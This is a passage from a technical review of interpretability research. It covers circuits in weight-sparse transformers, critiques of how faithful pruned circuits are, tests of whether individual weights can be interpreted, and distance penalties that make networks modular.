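At equal pretraining loss, the circuits from sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from dense models. This ratio was roughly the same at every task loss the circuits were required to reach. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and the model more capable, probably because there are more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

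Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they switched off only the few nodes in a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

### Sparsity by other routes

Removing weights from a finished model takes much less compute than training one with sparse weights, and people already do it to save memory, but it may not make the model's circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tests this on vision transformers, which classify images. Removing weights made the remaining ones more modular, but the circuits for individual classes were no smaller and overlapped just as much. This suggests that a model has to learn its task under the limit on weights for the limit to simplify its circuits, though the comparison with Gao and colleagues is loose because vision models may differ from language models in other ways.

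Another approach leaves the weights dense and makes only the activity sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did this in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) with a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. In each feedforward layer, at most 8 of 8,192 neurons are active on any token. They had an AI model describe what activated each of 100 neurons, then use the description to sort new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. It sorted correctly 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss, where guessing would give 50%.

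A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 67%. More neurons may therefore help a little, but most of the gain came from sparse activity. The Dragon Hatchling lacked this kind of comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. Their main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat". Eleven feedforward neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability of "eat", and without them only 20% of it remained. Of 15 further prompts, 14 needed fewer than about 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These numbers are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because each circuit covers a single prompt and the count leaves out the attention layers. The circuits show which neurons matter, but the connections between them are still dense, which makes it harder to work out how one affects the next.

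### The circuit that closes strings

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The opening quotation mark writes to residual channels that differ between single and double marks.
2. Two neurons in the earliest feedforward layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
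3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always about the same, so the head attends to wherever the detector was active, which is the opening mark. It copies the type from there to the last token.
4. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative value that of a single one.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number and measuring the loss on all kinds of code. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Treating the query as constant is thus a good but imperfect approximation, since it raises the loss about 18% as much as removing the head's output does.

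They also examined what one of the circuit's nodes does outside this task. Across the whole range of training data, the node that carries the head's output was positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the task uses only 9 of them, so understanding the circuit completely still leaves most of those connections unexplained.

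### The circuit that counts brackets

Every Python list opens and closes with a square bracket, so the model has to predict one closing bracket at the end of a flat list and two at the end of a list nested inside another. Gao and colleagues reduced the circuit for this task to seven nodes and four edges.

Each opening bracket activates a detector, and an attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far. This average indicates how deeply the list is nested. Two layers later, a second head writes a strong signal for two closing brackets only if the average is above a threshold.

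An average is a poor way to count because the result depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else. Among 10 tokens, two brackets give an average of 0.2 and one bracket gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit would treat the nested list as flat.

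Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, with nothing switched off. As predicted, the model wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and its errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. These results are some of the best evidence in the paper, because a description of a few nodes led to a correct prediction about behaviour that nobody had used to find those nodes. The dense models' errors also suggest that they count brackets in a similar way, although a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

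However, the short description leaves out a lot. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also omitted 11 attention channels and 48 feedforward neurons, with another 1,217 connections, which they judged redundant. They strengthened two of the remaining signals by hand to compensate for the missing parts.

They warn that rescaling signals like this can hide superposition, so they tested whether it was safe here. One attention layer seemed only to amplify a signal from the layer before it. Removing the attention layer's output to that signal's channel raised the loss by 0.004 per token. Replacing the output with a scaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007, so the layer was mostly, but not entirely, amplifying that signal.

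### Nodes that still have several meanings

The third circuit Gao and colleagues studied by hand, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a piece of text, was only partly readable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it. When the name comes up again, another head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. The idea is simple, but the circuit's seven attention channels have 100 connections in all, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without already knowing the task.

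Circuits for harder tasks generally included some nodes that were not monosemantic. Concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other jobs, although much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model. Alternatively, their models may have been too narrow, with thousands of channels, whereas a large sparse autoencoder has millions.

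In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe a public viewer for one of the sparse models, which they caution is not yet fully validated. They had to label each neuron twice, because its positive and negative activity can stand for different things. For example, one neuron responded most positively to the keyword "for" and most negatively to the function "sorted", so it is polysemantic even though each side is easy to label.

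The size of a node's activity can carry information too. The bracket circuit uses a stronger signal for deeper nesting, so a full explanation has to cover the signal's strength as well as when it is present. To see how often this matters, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but, surprisingly, their nodes were generally harder to restrict to two values, so making connections sparser can improve one measure of readability while worsening another.

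### A replication with a warning

A small circuit is only useful if the model really works that way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on English and then examined whether the circuits were faithful. The models had two layers and learned from simple stories. There were three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he";
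- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her";
- choosing between a question mark and a full stop.

On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, which avoids the advantage that counting edges gives sparse models. The basic result therefore holds up reasonably well in a different language, with different tasks and a fairer measure of size.

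Drori then tried the pruning method on a nonsensical task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. For example, the model was supposed to continue "when rita went to the woods," with another "when". No sensible language model does this, but pruning still found a circuit that did it with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real version of the task.

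This is possible because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and the search uses the task loss to pick among them. Earlier researchers had even gotten good performance on vision tasks by choosing parts of networks with random weights. The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring. But finding a small circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that the model contains a mechanism for it.

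The circuits for the real tasks also had problems. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when choosing "he" or "she". Pruning removed the queries and keys that made this possible, so the head attended equally to every token. The pruned circuit still worked because its remaining value channels were active almost only on names. Someone reading that circuit would not see that the full model attends strongly to the name.

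Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, and Drori labelled it accordingly. In the full model, though, its activity at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. This weakens Gao and colleagues' test of necessity, because switching off a node can harm the full model even if the node has a different function there than in the circuit.

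Drori's clearest test used the task with two names. During pruning, the two people in each sentence were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by correctly matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second method.

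Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched. These circuits used the faulty method, even though the full model mostly succeeds on the same sentences. The result depended on the random starting point, so a researcher who pruned only once could get either a circuit that uses the faulty method or one that doesn't.

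LayerNorm, the rescaling step, may be part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream by removing many of the contributions to it. The final rescaling then enlarges whatever is left, so a weak push towards the right answer can become a strong one. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the values from the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. In a model with 3,072 channels, the circuits also did better on same-gender sentences, but in one with 1,024 channels they did worse, so this did not fully solve the problem.

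### What the criticism applies to

Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, because the tests compare circuits with the models they came from and don't show that the sparse models themselves are any harder to understand. But the criticism also affects the evidence for sparse training, because the main measurement of the sparse models' advantage, the 16-fold difference in circuit size, came from the same kind of pruning.

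Drori set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average. Drori suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful, but using them produced circuits of around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) had already shown that a circuit's score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. The method also affects what the circuit has to do. If the other nodes are set to zero, for example, the circuit may have to replace a constant signal that they normally supply.

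Gao and colleagues describe a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which their circuits do not fully meet. Under this standard, a supposedly irrelevant node should be replaceable by any value it takes on other text, and nodes should be interchangeable between any two inputs that the explanation treats as the same. They argued that replacing nodes with their averages would usually harm performance, and so was unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is. Drori's nonsense task shows how a search can exploit ablation to make a model seem more interpretable than it is, at least when the replacement value is zero.

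The bracket circuit has better support than the average score because its description correctly predicted how the full model would fail. Many of Drori's circuits did not pass this kind of test. Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of individual nodes in the three hand-studied circuits by changing the nodes' activity and observing the effects. However, they chose those circuits because they seemed simple, so the three are not a fair sample of all 20.

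### Random and adversarial ablation

In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher proposed a stricter way to test circuits. The usual test switches off everything outside a circuit at once, so it can miss nodes whose effects cancel out. Suppose three nodes contribute 2, 5 and −5 to the score for the right answer, for a total of 2. A circuit containing only the first node also gives 2, so the other two seem irrelevant. But switching off only the second node lowers the total to −3, so the two omitted nodes do affect the answer.

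The remedy is to switch off different combinations of the omitted nodes. If these nodes are irrelevant, no combination should make much difference. With 100 omitted nodes there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try. A tester can pick combinations at random or use an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the combination that does the most damage.

An unrestricted adversary might also break a faithful circuit by finding a combination whose random noise spoils one input. Under the proposal, the adversary must therefore choose a single combination for a whole batch of inputs. The same researcher says a test like this would also remove the need to fix the rescaling step.

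In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split each table of weights in a dense model into many simple parts that add up to the original. An algorithm adjusts the parts so that as few as possible are needed on any input, and so that the output stays about the same when an adversary partly or completely removes the others (adversarial ablation). An earlier version of the method removed parts at random. They applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found that most of the parts were interpretable. They could also rewrite by hand some of what the model did when predicting emotions.

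The stricter standard is therefore practical for a small language model. The dispute about sparse models is not yet settled, because Gao and colleagues and Drori found their circuits with the simpler test. Drori suggests changing the pruning so that it finds faithful circuits, then checking whether those from sparse models are still smaller than those from dense models. The gap could shrink if faithful circuits need many more nodes, or grow because dense models have more overlapping signals that might cancel out.

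### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is not to search for circuits at all. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters. They looked at each weight's effect on text from across the training distribution, not just on one task. The rest of the model stays on, so no search can assemble a new mechanism from the remaining parts.

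Researchers set one nonzero weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. An AI model then received the most affected passages, with eight tokens of context on either side, and wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule was a short Python function that returns yes or no for every token. One successful rule checked whether the token was "import" or "from".

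To score a rule, they ran the model with the weight switched on only where the rule says yes, and again with it on only where the rule says no. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L(yes) and L(no) the losses in the two test runs. Then

recovery = (L₁ − L(yes)) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = (L₁ − L(no)) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only on tokens that match the rule lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on all other tokens lowers the loss to 2.008, inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and matched no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that matched every token would get a perfect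 score. A random rule that meets this condition should score no more than about 0.5.

The best of 100 rules could match by luck, so they tested it on text they hadn't used to choose it. The strictest version of the test used ten separate slices of new text and required the average score to be reliably high. They applied the method to the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

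| Model | Same text used to write the rule | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*Share of sampled nonzero weights that counted as interpretable*

The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it grows in relative terms as the test gets stricter. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the study's ICML 2026 version, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the rates for a single new slice. The strictest test gives lower but more trustworthy figures. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in their scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia. Many of the apparent successes in Pythia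 therefore depended on which text the researchers used.

The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four AI models wrote the rules, but the rates differed by up to 30 percentage points, so the percentages depend partly on how skilled the rule-writing model is. The dense models may also be at a disadvantage because removing a single weight from them usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to measure. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking among weights with effects of similar size. Width could also account for part of the difference between Drori's dense model, which has 128 channels, and the sparse models, which have at least 1,024.

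Examining a neuron's individual weights can reveal more than labelling the neuron. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. A neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to such verbs, and three suppress the neuron on verbs of thought, such as "believed". Most of the others respond to punctuation.

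The method can also miss a weight that has a simple explanation. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. Among rules that used only the current token, the best score for this weight was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could use context up to eight tokens back, the best score rose to 0.83. Other weights may depend on more distant context, or on meanings that a short Python function can't easily express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The rates are therefore a lower bound on the share of weights that have a simple description of this kind.

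Of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled in the Python model, 85% failed the strictest test. The result is more encouraging for weights with large effects, about a quarter of which passed in the sparse models. They add that the great majority of all parameters in the sparse models are interpretable if one counts the zeros, but the zeros have no effect on what the models compute. They sampled only feedforward layers, so these rates leave out the attention channels that perform much of the computation in the string and bracket circuits. A successful rule also describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it contributes. For the weight that matters at "import" and "from", someone would still have to work out what signal it passes on and how later layers use it.

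## Penalising long connections between neurons placed in space

A weight-sparse network has few connections, but they can join any two neurons in neighbouring layers, so a drawing of the network may still be tangled. Liu and colleagues designed brain-inspired modular training, which penalises long connections, to produce a drawing that a person can read.

### How the penalty works

Liu and colleagues lay the network out on a flat sheet. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, with a small gap between rows. The length of a connection is

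d = A × Δx + y

where Δx is how far apart its two neurons are sideways, as a share of the row's width, y is the gap between rows, and A sets how much sideways distance counts. Liu and colleagues add λ times the sum of d|w| to the prediction loss, plus a small charge for the biases. If A is zero, all connections have the same length and the penalty is ordinary L1.

In the experiments on formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1. A weight of 1 that spans 0.05 of the row has a length d of 2 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it spans 0.5 of the row, its length is 1.1, so its penalty is 5.5 times as large. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with a constant strength of λd. A weight stays nonzero only if reducing it further would raise the prediction loss at least that fast, so the longer connection has to be 5.5 times as useful to remain.

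### Why neurons have to swap places

Training changes the weights but not the neurons' positions. To move a function from one neuron to another across a layer, training would have to build up weights at the new neuron while shrinking them at the old one, and it can get stuck at the first step.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and is half a row away from both of its partners. Its wiring penalty is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. An idle neuron near the partners could carry the same signal with a penalty of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. To take over 1% of the signal, the idle neuron needs two weights of 0.1, because the signal is multiplied by both. The original neuron's weights can then fall only to about 0.995, so the total penalty rises from 2.2 to 0.04 + 2.19 = 2.23. Gradient descent, the usual training method, takes small steps that lower the loss, so it doesn't move the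 signal to the closer neuron.

Liu and colleagues therefore pause every 200 steps to swap the positions of neurons within the same layer, moving each neuron's weights with it. This leaves the network's output unchanged. There are too many possible orderings to try them all, so the program ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights and selects only the top few, k. It tests swapping each of these with every other neuron in the layer, and makes the swap that shortens the wiring most, if any does. With n neurons per layer and L layers, the work grows in proportion to n × k × L.

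They compared the components on a small network that had to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network with no visible modules, while the distance penalty and swaps together gave two clear parallel modules. But when they deleted the smallest weights to see how far each network would shrink, the distance penalty did as well without swaps as with them, so swaps seem to make the layout tidier without helping the network shrink further.

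### Formulas, arithmetic and handwritten digits

The first tests used formulas with a known structure. One network was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, and it split into two separate parts. Another was trained to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one layer, only one neuron stayed active, and its activity closely followed the sum under the square root.

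These networks are small enough to write out by hand. The first one computes x² roughly as

−1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

where σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth relative of the ReLU. This gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, where the right answer is 1 both times. A reader can see exactly what the network does, including where it goes wrong.

Modular addition was harder to interpret. In this task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, as a clock does with 12. The network formed three modules, two of which arranged the numbers in a circle and one in a bow-tie shape. Earlier researchers had found such circles only after further mathematical processing, but here the circles lined up with individual neurons. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module.

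Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but a vote among three reliable voters would usually come out the same without one of them. It may be more accurate to say that each module narrows down the answer and the network needs all three to single out one number.

A tidy diagram can also suggest an explanation that is wrong, or at least incomplete. Another network learned to combine rearrangements of four objects. Only nine of its input neurons stayed active, and one of them recorded whether a rearrangement was odd or even. Mathematicians can represent these rearrangements as 3 × 3 tables of numbers, which also have nine entries, and Liu and colleagues first describe this match as exact agreement with the theory. In an appendix, they tested whether the nine neurons were a linear recoding of those tables. The best fit left 56% of the neurons' squared values unexplained, so they concluded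 that the network was doing something else, perhaps combining several representations.

The diagrams also vary from one training run to the next. Adding random noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights of a network trained on modular addition noticeably changed the connections in its later layers. Different random starts gave different trees, though most had an odd number of modules. A researcher who wants to explain the task, rather than one trained network, therefore has to compare several diagrams.

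On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons in three dimensions to preserve the layout of the image. The network dropped the outer pixels, which are always blank, moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, and kept 38 prominent visual features. Most weights in its middle layer were negative. Liu and colleagues don't know why this happened, but they suggest that the layer detects patterns a digit should not contain. The network is much sparser than an ordinary one, but they explain it far less completely than they explain the formulas.

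### How much accuracy the penalty costs

Liu and colleagues say their method makes networks interpretable with "no or modest" loss of performance, but their results only partly fit this description.

| Task | Measure | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Square root of a sum of squares | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
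| Regression with a small transformer | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss rose about eightfold on the formulas with shared squares and elevenfold on the square root. The errors are still small in absolute terms. The typical error on the square root grew from about 0.01 to 0.04, for answers that range from 0 to 2.8. "Modest" is fair if a rough answer will do, but not if the network has to be precise. The half-point drop in accuracy on digits also means a third more mistakes.

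### Gathering scattered modules in one place

The published version of the paper reports that the method gave the highest modularity score on every test problem. That is weak evidence of legibility, because Clune and colleagues had already found that penalising connections raises this score even on a task that doesn't divide into parts. A better test is whether the visible clusters have different functions.

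In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) looked for this correspondence in a recurrent network with 400 neurons on a 20 × 20 grid. The network learned 20 tasks, many of which share subtasks, modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The researchers grouped the neurons by how much their activity varied on each task, then counted isolated neurons, those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times.

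Networks trained with the distance penalty had far fewer isolated neurons than their shuffled versions, while those trained with L1 or no penalty had about as many as shuffling would give. Networks trained on these tasks were already known to form groups of neurons with similar functions, so the distance penalty's main contribution here was to bring each group together in space, which fits the symmetry argument.

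The abstract of *Growing Brains* also claims superior performance. The distance penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 on the square grid. But the two penalties were about equal when the neurons were in a single line, both on the original tasks and on a harder set of 84 tasks.

### Disabling one module at a time

Neurons that are active on the same tasks may not be responsible for performing them, so disabling a module is a stronger test of its role. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, using small networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent moved through a tiny grid, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to reach the correct one of two keys.

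They changed the penalty so that it grows with the logarithm of each weight. The L1 penalty is the same for one weight of 2 as for two weights of 1. For connections of length 1, the new penalty is log(1 + 2) ≈ 1.10 for the single weight and 2 × log(1 + 1) ≈ 1.39 for the pair, so it favours a few strong connections over many weak ones.

As the penalty increased, the networks split into modules by direction of movement, for example one for left and right and another for up and down. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, which makes sense because both need it.

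Soligo and colleagues wanted to find the modules automatically, since judging them by eye is subjective and impractical for large networks. A standard clustering algorithm tended to split modules between layers. They improved it by merging neighbouring clusters whenever this raised the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the share of a module's total connection strength that stays inside the module. The second measures how well the clusters of connections match clusters of neurons that are active together.

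Disabling a module by setting all its parameters to −50 cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. Reversing the signs of the parameters in the second network's module made the agent move the wrong way. Its up and down moves went from 37 successes for every failure to 103 failures for every success. The modules therefore have a functional role in these moves. They were less cleanly separated in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling the left-right module cut left and right moves by only 42%.

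At the point where modules appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer on average, but the final networks had at least roughly 90% fewer parameters.

The method also exposed a flaw in an agent trained to play the video game Pong. The agent's network formed just one module, but its diagram showed strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The opponent always follows the ball, so the agent had come to rely on the opponent's position and could fail against an opponent who played differently. Soligo and colleagues retrained the agent without that input, and it lost little performance. Other researchers had already found this flaw, but the example shows that a readable diagram can help people find such problems.

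These are the best results so far for using distance penalties to make networks easier to understand. But movement on a grid divides naturally into directions, and a person knows in advance what the modules should be. Nobody knows whether most of what a language model does divides as neatly.

### Does distance help more than sparsity alone?

A distance penalty also makes a network sparse, so some of the benefit may come from sparsity alone. To separate the two effects, Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks on handwritten digits in five ways and ran the same automated circuit search on each.

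The search used activation patching, which copies a neuron's activity from one run of the network into another. To find neurons that detect circles, Nainani ran the network on a 3, replaced one neuron's activity at a time with its activity from a run on an 8, and kept the neurons that moved the output furthest towards the network's output for an 8. A second search, for neurons that detect straight lines, used 4s and 9s. The table gives the remaining gap between the circuit's output and the full network's (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals.

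| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 |
| Distance penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 |
| Distance penalty with swaps | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |

Most of the improvement comes from L1. Distance and swaps together helped further with circles, but for straight lines the difference from L1 is well within the margin of error. They also made the circuits sparser, with about 1.4% of the possible connections remaining in the circle circuit, compared with 4.5% under L1 and 13.7% with no penalty. The search was also faster, but only by about two seconds in 95.

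Nainani concludes that the full method is the best of the five, and it does have the best averages. However, the confidence intervals come from resampling images for a single network of each type, so they leave out the differences between training runs, which Liu and colleagues found to be large. An 8 also differs from a 3 in more than its closed loops, so the "circle" neurons may be detecting strokes on the left rather than loops.

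Swaps raised memory use during training by about half and made training take much longer. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, attributed most of their extra training time to the penalty itself, so the overhead probably depends on the network and the code.

Nainani also raises the more basic worry that a penalty leaving fewer neurons in use might push more features into each of them. The circuit would then be small and easy to find, but its neurons would be polysemantic. None of Nainani's measurements can rule this out, because they are connection counts and output comparisons, not tests of what any neuron represents.

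### Modular networks with mixed neurons

There is some evidence for this worry from neuroscience, where researchers use similar penalties to study why brains are organised as they are. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced spatially embedded recurrent networks, whose 100 neurons have fixed positions in a three-dimensional box. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, give the penalty as

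γ × sum of |w × d × c|

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, d is the straight-line distance between two neurons, and c is their communicability. Communicability adds up all the routes between the two neurons through the network, counting shorter routes more heavily. The penalty is therefore largest for long connections between neurons that can already communicate easily.

The network is shown a goal in one corner of a small grid, has to store it through a delay, and then picks whichever of two options is closer to it. Networks with the spatial penalty became more modular than networks with an L1 penalty while still solving the task. But their neurons also had mixed selectivity, meaning that a single neuron responded to a combination of things, such as the goal and the options. Neuroscientists count this as a success because many neurons in real brains do the same.

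The modules narrow down where to look, but the neurons inside them still have several meanings each, which is a problem for a person trying to interpret the network. Nothing in the penalty discourages this, since it applies to connections regardless of what signals they carry. Mixing signals may even reduce wiring, because a neuron that combines two signals can pass on the result through one connection. Getting both modules and monosemantic neurons would probably require adding limits on activity like those that Whittington and colleagues studied.

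Sheeran and colleagues call the connections in these networks "readily interpretable", but they mean that the penalty explains the pattern of connections. In their example, the correlation between a connection's length and its relative strength was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, when length accounted for only about 8% of the variation in strength. Even a perfect correlation would not show what the network was computing.

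Later work has moved further towards modelling the brain. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that recurrent networks predicted human brain scans only if their spatial layout matched the real arrangement of brain regions. This is evidence that the networks resemble brains, but not that they are easier for humans to interpret.

### Distance in software and in hardware

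In all these networks, the researcher chooses the positions that neurons can occupy. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* that if neurons could move freely under such a penalty, they would probably all gather at the centre, where every connection is short, and the pressure to form modules would disappear.

In the spiking networks built by Mészáros and colleagues, the further apart two neurons are, the longer a spike takes to travel between them. Long connections therefore help the network compare sounds from different moments, even though a distance penalty discourages them. Training adjusted the positions of 128 neurons along with their weights, and the network learned to recognise spoken digits. Inputs for similar sound frequencies came to connect to neurons in similar places. Strengthening the distance penalty made the networks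 steadily more modular, but the researchers could not say what the individual clusters did, which they attribute to the simplicity of the task.

Seet and colleagues argued in June 2026 that hardware should enforce locality. In software, they write, a neuron's position is arbitrary and exists for "bookkeeping purposes". Graphics processors move data so quickly that designers can connect everything to everything and have little reason not to. If hardware could carry only a little information between distant parts, designers would have to keep most computation local. Each unit would then need to do more than an ordinary artificial neuron to make up for the missing connections.

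The argument rests on an analogy with simpler models. A generalised additive model predicts

y = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

with a separate curve for each input, so a person can plot every curve and see what each input contributes. These models compete well with neural networks on small tables of data. They do badly when the answer depends on many inputs in combination, and adding terms for the combinations makes them harder to compute and to read. Seet and colleagues would allow such terms but charge more for those that combine more inputs.

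They then compare possible machines. Analogue electronic chips already exist, but their units can't do enough to replace the missing connections. Electrochemical devices that work like biological neurons could do more, but are hard to simulate accurately. They think highly of molecular machines, whose rigid molecules change shape to carry out logic, but nobody has a practical way to make them.

Seet and colleagues offer no experiments, and the weakest part of their case is the claim that local connections make a system readable. More powerful units could move the complexity from the connections into the units. The brain is the one local, low-bandwidth system known to work at scale, and it isn't readable. Enforcing locality also doesn't require new machines, because software can fix the weights of long connections at zero. New hardware would mainly change the incentives, because a dense model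 would no longer be the easy choice. Seet and colleagues doubt that companies would give up performance for interpretability alone, and think the machines would also have to save energy.

### What researchers have tried in language models

No one appears to have trained a full language model with a distance penalty on its weights, although Liu and colleagues suggested doing so in 2023. Their only transformer had two layers with one attention head each. It saw one example of a number multiplied by a hidden factor and had to multiply a new number by the same factor. Even with the penalty, no single neuron in this tiny model identified the factor, which was the most important quantity in the task. Several neurons carried information about it, and pairs of neurons encoded it in a nonlinear way.

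The method is also awkward to apply to transformers. Neurons in an attention layer can be swapped only within their own head, though whole heads can be swapped with each other. Every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so all the layers have to share one ordering of its channels. Liu and colleagues removed LayerNorm because its rescaling works against sparsity. Removing it did no harm in a two-layer transformer, but they had no principled way to include it.

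Related work on language models constrains something else:

- *TopoLM* (2024) trains a 12-layer model in the style of GPT-2 so that neighbouring units respond alike, which serves as a stand-in for short wiring.
- *Topoformer* (2025) builds local connections into the attention layers.
- *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) penalises attention between separate blocks of text, so its distances are between words rather than neurons.
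- *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) restricts how attention heads exchange information in a model with 29 million parameters. Complete separation of the heads cost 8% in performance, and a looser version cost 2.5%.

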